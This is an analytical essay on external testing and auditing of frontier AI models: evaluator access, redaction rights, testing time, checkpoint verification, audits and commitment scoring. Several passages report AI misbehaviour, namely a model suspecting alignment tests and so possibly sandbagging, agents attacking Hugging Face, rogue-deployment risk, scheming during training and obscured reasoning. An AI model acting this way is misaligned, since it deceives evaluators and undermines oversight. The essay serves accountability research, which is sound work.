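Deeper access can change how evaluators interpret a result. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it understood that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly. Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of those samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, versus 0% under comparison conditions. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have reported the good behaviour but missed the main reason to doubt it.

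Even full access to a finished model comes too late for the risks of internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and nobody can assess those by prompting the model. This is a strong argument for access during development, but it applies mainly to loss of control. An evaluator testing whether customers can get help with a weapon still needs the release candidate.

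Sometimes outsiders can't run the necessary test. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it retrained them to see how dangerous an attacker could make them. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI instead asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final process after their comments and explained which recommendations it had rejected. Such a review can expose a badly designed experiment, but the reviewers depend on the developer for the data. A commitment should therefore make clear whether an outsider will test the model or review the company's tests.

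Conversations with employees help evaluators learn what to ask for. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said employees "help you find your blind spots." OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo lists approved employees, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who gets in touch. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, but that is unlikely to reassure an employee who wants to report a problem discreetly. The company could instead protect its secrets by limiting the topics discussed and let the evaluator choose whom to meet.

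### Redaction and unfavourable findings

A redaction right lets the developer remove material from an evaluator's report before publication. The important details are the permitted reasons for removal and who makes the final decision. Under SecureBio's rules, developers can identify confidential business information for removal but can't hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio also states whether the removals materially affect its conclusions.

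OpenAI's contract excerpts give the company much more control. Evaluators must submit their work for written approval before publishing it. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit approval to those grounds. Confidential information includes the evaluator's own work and the terms of the agreement, so an evaluator may need permission even to disclose those terms.

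The excerpts also classify the outputs of unreleased models, including particular versions, as confidential. Read literally, this covers results from a near-final version even after the product goes on sale, if OpenAI never released that exact version. Under another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then OpenAI will probably have replaced the product. OpenAI has approved reports by METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular, but outsiders can't tell whether it has refused others.

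Later terms are more specific. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of its November agreement, under which OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so. Attestation guards against publishing one employee's mistake, and the right to report a refusal discourages OpenAI from refusing for convenience.

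A deadline would strengthen any redaction clause. The developer could have ten working days to identify material it wants redacted and give a reason, after which the evaluator could publish. Without a deadline, the developer could block a report by never finishing its review.

### Escalation to the board and retaliation

The forum's letter calls for prompt and unfiltered communication with the board. Directors can then read the confidential version and question the launch before it happens, even if the evaluator and the company are still arguing about redactions. Directors may lack the expertise to judge what they read, or may agree with management anyway, but they could not later claim that they had not been told. A contract should let the evaluator contact the board directly, since the managers who handle the evaluation may also want the product released on time.

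A developer can punish an evaluator by inviting someone else next time, without suing it or cutting its fee. Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 cannot address this use of future access to influence a current evaluation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". The letter's proposals on lawsuits and funding would help an evaluator survive a dispute but would not restore its access.

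One remedy is for the agreement to cover several releases. An evaluator with guaranteed access to a developer's next three major models has less to fear from publishing a harsh report on the first. The developer could end the agreement early only for a listed reason, such as a leak, and would have to announce the termination. This would make it harder to replace an incompetent evaluator, so the listed reasons should include missed deadlines and serious errors.

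### Why developers want limits

Developers generally accept outside testing in principle but reserve the right to decide how much. Frontier Model Forum (2025), a report by the large developers' industry body, endorses third-party assessments "where appropriate". In September 2026 OpenAI published principles that extend outside assessment to a model's whole life, as reported in Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. The principles provide for proportionate access, within legal, security and intellectual property limits.

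An evaluator with access to training code may learn trade secrets that cost a fortune to develop. Evaluators largely accept this concern, and the forum's letter lists intellectual property among the grounds for redaction. The dispute is over how much a company may redact on those grounds. It can reasonably hide how it trained a model, but protecting trade secrets hardly justifies hiding whether the model deceived its testers. When a finding involves both, the evaluator can publish the conclusion and disclose that some of the evidence has been withheld.

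Security is also a serious reason for caution, since every extra person with access gives thieves another target. Apollo proposes sharing sensitive information with as few people as practical. Evaluators can also work on the company's premises and machines, as its employees do, so security is a better reason to embed them than to give them a restricted version of the model over the internet.

Developers can also worry that an evaluator will learn their methods and then join a rival. The letter contains no specific answer to this. Companies face the same risk with their own employees and manage it largely through confidentiality agreements, which evaluators sign too. A waiting period before joining a competitor would add protection, but it would make recruitment harder in a very small field.

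A developer's rivals can also gain influence over an evaluator through ownership. AEF-1 prohibits control by the company under test but, as Bak-Coleman points out, does not expressly prohibit control by its competitors. Goodfire, one of the four assessors OpenAI announced in November, had received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Even so, a rule against control by any frontier developer would benefit both OpenAI and the public.

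OpenAI also argues that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet. This is true, and it is a good reason to start with a trial and revise the terms, but not to leave out basic terms. OpenAI has already published a detailed list of what evaluation reports should contain, from the version tested to the computing budget, without waiting for an agreed standard. It could do the same for the rights it gives evaluators.

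### Were METR's early tests an audit?

In early 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for the ability to acquire resources and copy themselves. Some people called this work an audit, but METR said it was not one, citing confidentiality terms and insufficient access. OpenAI's account of GPT-4 supports METR on access, since the testers could not retrain the model and did not have the version OpenAI released.

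METR was right to reject the label. An auditor compares a company's claims or conduct with a standard. METR could test a model's capabilities, but no frontier developer had yet published a safety policy, so METR had no policy to check the company against. The label mattered because readers might have taken a limited experiment on an early model as outside approval of the finished product.

Evaluators have gained more access since then. METR and Apollo have been able to read the reasoning of OpenAI's models since GPT-5, and some evaluators receive versions without safeguards. Anthropic has hosted METR staff as embedded evaluators. Companies now have published policies that an outsider could check their conduct against, although most testing still examines the models instead. Evaluators also disclose their working conditions more often, and their disclosures show that these conditions can be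 poor.

According to SecureBio's disclosure for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI had agreed to five business days of testing before release, but SecureBio received four and reduced the scope of its assessment as a result. AEF-1's guidance is that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Kokotajlo thinks evaluators will get better terms only when the law requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be.

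## Checking that the plan is followed during testing

SecureBio counted the days it received with GPT-6 Astra and published the number, so readers know it lost one of the five agreed days. Most checking during testing is record-keeping of this kind. Somebody has to do it while the tests are running, because few people will remember two months later exactly when an evaluator's account started working.

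### Six checks, in order

| Check | Who can do it | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix and date the plan before results exist | The developer publishes it; anyone can save a copy | A dated page and a copy in an outside archive |
| 2. Confirm that the tested checkpoint is the release candidate | Someone with access to the model's files; a remote evaluator can check only roughly | Matching codes for the two sets of files |
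| 3. Log days, staff, computing budget and access | Developer and evaluator, separately | Two logs and the computing bills |
| 4. Record refused requests | The evaluator | A dated list of requests and answers |
| 5. Record every deviation with its reason | Whichever side notices first; the other can comment | An entry made on the day |
| 6. Sign the record | The evaluator as well as the developer | A signed statement, including any disagreement |

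A plan's early date means little if the developer already knows the results. A company that has tested a model privately for two months can publish its plan on the day outside testers arrive and leave out whatever went badly. The plan should therefore list the tests the company has already run. If part of the plan has to stay secret, the company can publish a hash of that part, which is a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters the text. An auditor can later recalculate the hash from the secret text and check that it matches the published one. But a company could publish hashes of three different plans and later reveal the most convenient one, so each model should have only one plan and one hash.

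Hashes can also identify a checkpoint. The developer calculates a code from the model's files when testing starts and again at release, and an embedded evaluator or auditor confirms that the codes match. The safeguards need to be recorded separately, because a company can change a filter outside the model without changing the model's files. An evaluator working over the internet can't see the files, but it can ask the model the same few hundred questions during testing and after release. Large differences in the answers would suggest that the model was switched. Similar answers would be weak evidence that it wasn't, since neighbouring checkpoints can behave almost identically.

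In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR used both remotely, so it probably had to rely on OpenAI to identify them correctly. METR's statement is still clearer than OpenAI's account of the o3 tests a year earlier, which left doubt about which version METR had evaluated. However, METR did not say how many days it had, so a reader could check the checkpoint against a plan but not the testing time.

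The developer and the evaluator should keep separate logs because they may count days of access differently. A developer may start counting when it sends a password, and an evaluator when the password works. If the logs disagree by three days, somebody can investigate. The logs should also record why any computing credit went unspent. An evaluator that used $60,000 of its $200,000 may have needed no more, or it may have hit a cap on requests.

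METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a good model for recording requests. It lists five subjects on which METR asked Anthropic for more detail, with the response to each, which is much more informative than a statement that the company cooperated. For example, METR asked how Anthropic had estimated the growth in effective computing power between models. Anthropic first supplied a little about its method and later more, but METR could not directly verify the estimates.

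Subjects that the two sides exclude in advance belong on the same list. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside investigators examined the agents' behaviour. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. A reader who didn't know about this exclusion might take the investigators' silence about training to mean that they had looked and found nothing.

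Each deviation from the plan should be recorded with its reason, because the reason often determines who is responsible. If an evaluator starts a week late, the developer may have failed to provide access or the evaluator may have failed to find staff. A reason recorded that day is more reliable than one written after both sides know the results, when each has an incentive to blame the other.

An evaluator's signature is weaker evidence if the developer can stop the evaluator from publishing. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said there was an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and that METR had not changed any conclusion because of their review. It also warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information,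 so the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

A contract can solve part of this problem by letting the evaluator publish the basic record of days, checkpoint, access and refusals without the developer's approval. This record contains few secrets. If its dates would reveal the company's schedule, the evaluator can wait until release day to publish it.

### The Larch-2 plan in practice

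The outside evaluators in the invented Larch-2 plan are the Fenwick Institute and Quayside Security. Suppose their records show that Fenwick received 20 days but spent the first 12 on an earlier checkpoint, while Quayside tested only the release candidate, for nine days.

| Working days | Fenwick | Quayside | Total | Promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On an earlier checkpoint | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| On the release candidate | 8 | 9 | 17 | 40 |
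| All testing | 20 | 9 | 29 | 40 |

The release candidate received 8 + 9 = 17 of the 40 promised days, or 42.5%. If each team had three people, that is 51 of the 120 promised person-days. Yet the company could truthfully announce that two outside organisations tested the model, that they had 29 days between them, and that Fenwick had its full 20. Readers can see the whole shortfall only if the days are counted separately for each checkpoint.

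The company has broken the plan even if, as it might argue, the earlier checkpoint was the release candidate when Fenwick started and the company changed the model on day 13. The plan gives each organisation five extra days after a change, so Fenwick should have had 25 days, not 20, and Quayside's nine days would still be too few. A dated entry naming the release candidate at the start would have prevented this argument.

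Fenwick's 12 early days may still have been useful. In July 2026, Apollo Research proposed that outsiders examine training runs as well as finished models, according to MINT Research. Apollo expects some signs of scheming, where a model secretly works against its developers, to appear partway through training and disappear from view before the end, so testing only the final checkpoint could miss them. This is a good reason to promise testing days on earlier checkpoints too, but not to count them as days on the release candidate.

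### How much time evaluators have had

Reports of shortened testing go back at least to July 2024, when the Washington Post, citing unnamed people, wrote that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days for evaluations that used to take months. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, while some testers of o3 were getting less than a week. OpenAI said that automation and other efficiencies had shortened its tests, and that it tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

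Both stories relied on anonymous sources, but OpenAI's replies did not really contradict the claim that testing had become shorter. The dispute was over whether shorter testing was worse. Automation can save days on tests that a company has already designed, but it saves much less time on finding dangers nobody has thought to test for. Neither story showed that OpenAI had broken a testing commitment, because it had not promised to test for a set number of days.

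Apart from SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra, the figures for 2026 describe other kinds of work:

- A METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, as METR's *Updates* records in March.
- One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring, according to METR's entry for October.
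- The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to MINT Research.

The three-week projects examined the companies' monitoring rather than a product about to go on sale, so they don't show that evaluators now get three weeks instead of days for testing before release. Too few comparable figures exist to say whether that testing time rose or fell in 2026. Developers could easily fix this by publishing the number of days each outside evaluator gets.

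### Compliance audits

A compliance audit is an outside check of whether a developer followed its own stated policy. An auditor of the Larch-2 plan would compare it with the two logs, check the computing bills and interview staff on both sides. The auditor could find the missing 23 days this way, without querying Larch-2.

Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, argue for such audits, which they call compliance reviews. They distinguish these from reviews of whether a policy is adequate, and set out the practical questions a company has to settle: who reviews, what information the reviewer sees, how to assess compliance, what to disclose, what should happen after a failure, and when to hold the review.

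Fenwick and Quayside would be poor auditors because each would be ruling on its own dispute with the developer, though their logs would be the best evidence. The auditor of a single plan should finish before release, because an annual review, the interval Anthropic once promised for its policy, might come when Larch-2 had already been on sale for eleven months. The auditor should also publish a finding for each clause, since a general verdict of "largely compliant" could hide the 42.5%.

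Auditors could usefully read a policy before the company adopts it and mark every clause they couldn't check, such as one that applies only "where appropriate", because a later audit can't fix the wording.

The most ambitious proposal comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and the lead author of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, co-founded it and announced its launch in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he writes that he wants to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". AVERI's founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), has 48 authors and defines such auditing as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on "deep, secure access to non-public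 information".

An AVERI-style audit is broader than a compliance audit, because the auditor may judge a company by standards the company didn't write. It also covers internal use of AI, information security and how the company makes decisions about safety, as well as released products. A company could therefore pass a compliance audit of its testing plan but do badly in an AVERI-style audit because its model is easy to steal.

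The paper describes four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) and recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally. A higher level gives readers more reason to trust the findings. The technology newsletter article *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* summarises the scale as running from limited to very high assurance, with greater access and a more comprehensive assessment at each level. A developer that promises an audit should state the level along with the auditor's name, because "an outside audit" could otherwise mean either a quick look at documents or months of work inside the company.

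At higher levels, the developer must also show outsiders more of its secrets. The paper's emphasis on secure access is sensible, but auditors still have to work out how to arrange that access. AVERI's 2026 pilot addressed one part of this problem.

### AVERI's pilot with Google

Evaluators want to keep their test questions secret from developers, and developers don't want to hand over copies of their models, which an evaluator could leak. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, "frontier class" model, which was meant to protect both the questions and the model. Its partners were AVERI, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the privacy software group OpenMined, and MLCommons, which maintains AI benchmarks.

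The partners used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. According to MINT Research, the evaluation worked as follows:

1. Both sides approved the code that the enclave would run.
2. AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's model went into the enclave.
3. The model answered there.
4. AVERI alone decrypted the answers and graded them.
5. AVERI gave Google a confidential report.

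The Singapore institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator saw the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and Google didn't see the questions or the answers.

The method solves a real problem, and its computing overhead was reportedly below 5%. Reviewing code and negotiating legal agreements was the greater burden. But the partners could not inspect all of Google's code, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted. Google's own services also signed and verified the hardware's report of what the enclave was running, so outsiders still had to trust Google to some extent.

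Google's phrase "frontier class" is a generous description of the model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google had described it as the fastest and cheapest model in its family and had made it generally available a year earlier. It fitted on a single processor, whereas a flagship model may need many. AVERI did not publish a score, so the public learned that the method works but not how well the model did.

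The pilot's technical setup could help check that a testing plan is followed, although nobody in the pilot checked whether Google had followed a policy. If the enclave also recorded a hash of the model's files, a remote evaluator could confirm that it had tested the release candidate without seeing the weights.

AVERI took no payment for the pilot. It refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts computing credit from several, including Google DeepMind. This arrangement may work for one small test, but not for regular audits of every large developer, which Illinois will require from 2028. Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule that companies may pay for an audit but not choose the auditor. The rule matters more, because an auditor has much less reason to please a client that can't replace it.

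### METR's Frontier Risk Report

An audit can cover several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part voluntarily. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not make it very hard to stop.

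Each company provided access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR describes the four companies' contributions together and says it tried not to invite comparisons of their capabilities or safety. This probably made the companies more willing to take part, but it also spared the least forthcoming of them embarrassment.

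METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve that report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. METR therefore had more freedom than in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol a few months later, when the text needed OpenAI's approval.

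The handling of omissions was weaker. Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says nothing else important to its conclusions was missing. It also admits that it did not specifically note the removal of some interesting supporting details, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A count of removals for each company would have helped readers judge the omissions without revealing any secrets.

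Each company could also leave the exercise silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. A fifth company could have joined, disliked its private report and left, and the public would still have seen a report on four companies. METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the terms.

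Letting companies withdraw silently is defensible in a first trial, since some might otherwise have refused to take part, but a testing commitment should not allow it. If a developer has named METR in advance, anyone can notice if the report never appears.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodically assessing a whole company looks much more promising for the risk of misaligned AI than assessing one model at its public release. A company could do both by promising to assess its internal AI on a fixed date each year and to spend a set number of days assessing each release candidate. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise from August to October 2026.

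### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reasoning

METR has also reviewed reports in which Anthropic argues that the risk from its models is low. In these reviews, the reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and may do so without running new tests. METR's first such review, in 2025, covered Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to sabotage work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe.

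METR began by giving Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability from its testers. METR asked Anthropic to let employees see the company's answers so that they could notice a false one. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen those answers. By the end of the review it had managed to interview only one, who did not substantially contradict the company.

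METR and Anthropic learned more from the follow-up questions than they would have from a signed form alone. Anthropic had first said that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning while it does something else. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

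Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions were fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions reasonable and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one. A review like this puts little burden on a developer and gives readers an independent opinion on text they can't see.

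Later reviews followed a similar process. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) says it asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covered whether the same model could take over research and development.

| Subject of the review | Main dates | Anthropic's control over publication | Changes it led to |
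|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Review before publication | None |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | METR reworded one minor point |
| Automated research | 6 March to 27 April 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | None |

A general veto is a serious weakness because it would let a company suppress a review it disliked. In both 2026 reviews, however, Anthropic let METR say publicly that the work was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide, unlike a silent exit from the Frontier Risk Report. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact reviews but not veto them.

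The review of automated research found a factual error. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic contacted the five who had not initially answered "unlikely" again, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence with METR, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 negative answers and one missing.

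METR published two versions of this review, one of Anthropic's report as it stood and one that anticipated the correction, so readers can see both the error and the improved text. In 2025 METR had published only its later version, noting that the number of significant issues had fallen from six to three, and of minor ones from 17 to nine. Publishing both is better, because the final review alone can make the company's original work look more careful than it was.

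METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but its summary of the review says it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone (METR, 2026). It relied instead on its own evaluations and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. The summary appeared on 8 May, when Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months, so the review could correct the record but was too late to influence the decision to release the model.

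## Checking a release against the commitment from public documents

Most people who want to check a testing commitment have to rely on the commitment itself, the system card and whatever the outside evaluators published, because they can't see the developer's logs or interview its staff. These documents are enough to check some promises properly, and to show which others nobody outside the company can check.

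### A procedure for outsiders

1. Find the version of the commitment in force on the release date, and save a copy.
2. List the clauses that a public document could confirm or contradict.
3. Look for evidence on each clause in the system card and in the evaluators' own reports.
4. Mark each clause kept, broken, partly kept or not determinable.
5. Send the draft to the developer, with a question about every clause not marked as kept.
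6. Publish the marks, the evidence and the developer's reply.

The first step can go wrong because a policy page can change even when the policy doesn't. ConductAtlas (2026) compares dated copies of such pages. On 11 August 2026, it detected an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the company's document on its legal duties, but the only difference was a link to a new featured article. A checker who saw only the alert might have thought OpenAI had rewritten the framework.

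Anyone checking a release needs to identify the version of the model as well as the version of the policy. In August 2026 OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, while its coding product kept the July version under the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, distinguishes the two by month. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol dates from June, so it is not evidence about the August model, although a search for the name will return both the evaluation and the August model.

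When the developer and an evaluator both describe the evaluator's working conditions, the evaluator's account is usually better evidence. The developer's summary can still help, because the checker can ask about any differences between the two.

The four marks need firm definitions:

- **Kept** requires positive evidence, such as an evaluator's statement that it had 20 days.
- **Broken** requires evidence that the developer did something else.
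- **Partly kept** should come with a figure, such as nine days out of 20.
- **Not determinable** covers everything on which the public evidence is silent.

Omitting a fact counts as a breach only when the developer promised to publish it. If a company promised 20 days of testing and its system card doesn't say how many days it tested, readers can't determine whether it kept that promise. If it also promised to publish the number, it has broken that second promise.

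Two weeks is a reasonable time for the developer to reply. The published scoring should note a refusal to answer, but a refusal doesn't change a score from "not determinable" to "broken".

### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on the original wording, for a total of 480 scores.

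The researchers used only evidence that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They searched by hand and with an AI search service, then read the documents it found. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they scored the company's flagship model.

In Wang and colleagues' study, two researchers scored every indicator separately, each supplying a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole group discussed the other 117. This agreement is less impressive than the study suggests by calling it substantial, because about half of the final scores were positive, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues plausibly attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording. They also published all 480 scores with reasons, so readers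 can dispute any of them.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%. Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for large developers, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

The average for all 16 companies was 54% according to the abstract in the conference proceedings. Wang and colleagues gave 52% in another version of the abstract, which is still on the journal's web page. Neither abstract explains the difference, but changes to a few scores probably account for most of it. The company totals in the text of the results add up to 252 points out of 480, or 52.5%, while the table of individual scores adds up to 256, or 53.3%, because it has three more points for Palantir and one more for Scale AI. Neither total rounds to 54%, but the discrepancy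 is too small to affect any conclusion.

Palantir's three points matter more for the study's best-known finding, the average of 17% for protecting model weights. That commitment has three indicators: secure storage of the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The 17% corresponds to 8 points out of a possible 48, with Palantir among 11 companies on zero. But the table gives Palantir all three points, which raises the average to 23%, still a poor result, and leaves ten companies on zero.

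The overall average is also inflated because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks for watermarking such content. Without the four watermarking indicators, the average falls to about 47%.

### The red-teaming scores

Three of the indicators concern red-teaming, and the companies averaged 35% on them.

| Indicator | Companies that earned the point | Total |
|---|---|---|
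| Internal red-teaming | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI | 7 of 16 |
| External red-teaming | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI, Stability AI | 8 of 16 |
| Coverage of all the listed risks | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 of 16 |

Google scored 2 out of 3 points, or 67%. It earned the internal point because it had described a company-wide red team and its internal testing of Gemini, its flagship model. It earned the external point for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, an event for testing several companies' models, and for letting a few independent groups test Gemini. It missed the coverage point because its technical report discussed weapons and social harms but not the risks of the model using tools or interacting with other systems, which the White House text lists.

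The reasons for scoring a one or a zero are not always convincing. Cohere earned its external point only for taking part in the same challenge. IBM hired another company to red-team its Granite model but didn't get the point, because it hadn't described how the work was done. IBM's arrangement seems at least as close to the "independent domain experts" of the commitment. The published reason for Anthropic's point on coverage lists national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not tool use, and Google missed the same point because of that gap. Anthropic may have had better evidence elsewhere, but a reader can't tell from the stated reason.

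### Disclosure or conduct?

A zero in this study can mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work but published too little about it. Adobe, for instance, red-teamed its image generator internally but got no point because it hadn't made clear which risks the testing covered. The study therefore measures disclosure, and a company that tests carefully but publishes little will score worse than a less careful company that publishes more.

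Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They note that only the public reporting commitment, one of eight, required companies to publish anything, and that secrecy about security can be legitimate. They still think public evidence is a fair basis for scoring, because the commitments were public and prominent and the companies say they support transparency. Using only company documents also lets each company control its own score. They add that at least one company had published evidence for every security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

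That is a good reason to ask companies to publish more, but 54% is still not an estimate of the share of promises they kept. Scores can also be too high, since the study accepts companies' own descriptions and gives credit for a constructive step even where other conduct undermines it. Meta's work with child-safety groups, for example, earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Marking many of the zeros "not determinable" would have made the results more accurate, though less quotable.

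Companies' own verdicts are not a good substitute for an outside check. For example, Salesforce credited itself for a bug bounty without specifying that the bounty covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show completion, and that companies report what they have done, perhaps six months after signing. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists what it has done to meet each commitment. Such a page saves a checker days of searching, even if the checker disagrees with much of it.

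### Late and missing reports in 2025

Two releases in the spring of 2025 show how much can depend on what a company calls a model.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which is Google's term for a system card. Paying customers could already use the model. Google told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental, had already done safety testing, and would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published a short one on 16 April, 22 days after the release.

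OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April without publishing a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get one.

Google's explanation is the weaker of the two. A model that the public can use poses much the same risks whether or not it is labelled experimental, even though testing may well be unfinished when an experiment starts. Google said it had done the tests, so it could feasibly have published a short provisional card on the first day. In the White House commitments, companies promised reports on significant public releases but gave no deadline, so the fairest mark is "partly kept". The report appeared, but too late for anyone deciding whether to trust the model in its first three weeks.

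OpenAI had a better case for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. The same commitments probably didn't cover the model, because it was not OpenAI's most capable. But developers still had to build products on it without a system card.

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework the next day. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company planned to publish reports on capabilities and safeguards alongside each new model launch. The framework limits the promise to "major deployments", and OpenAI decides which deployments are major. Publishing a list of exempt releases in advance would have prevented both disputes.

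### GPT-6 Astra against OpenAI's framework

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, while version 2 of its Preparedness Framework still applied.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger thresholds. A model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity. Company officials said it needed extra safety layers during development and at release, according to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*.

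Two outside organisations, SecureBio and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested GPT-6.1 Astra before release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports the institute's findings. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, which turns developers' model cards into trading cards so readers can compare what each company discloses, also includes Astra.

| Promise in the framework | Public evidence | Mark |
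|---|---|---|
| Test a covered model before release | OpenAI described its internal tests on 1 September | Kept |
| Judge which threshold the model has reached | OpenAI announced Critical for cybersecurity | Kept |
| At Critical, have sufficient safeguards during development | OpenAI's statement that Astra needed extra layers | Not determinable |
| Have sufficient safeguards before release | OpenAI's own judgement | Not determinable |
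| Use outside evaluators, if OpenAI thinks it warranted and they are available | SecureBio and the UK institute tested the model | Kept |
| Publish the scope and results of testing for major deployments | A published system card | Kept, though OpenAI need not mark what it removed |

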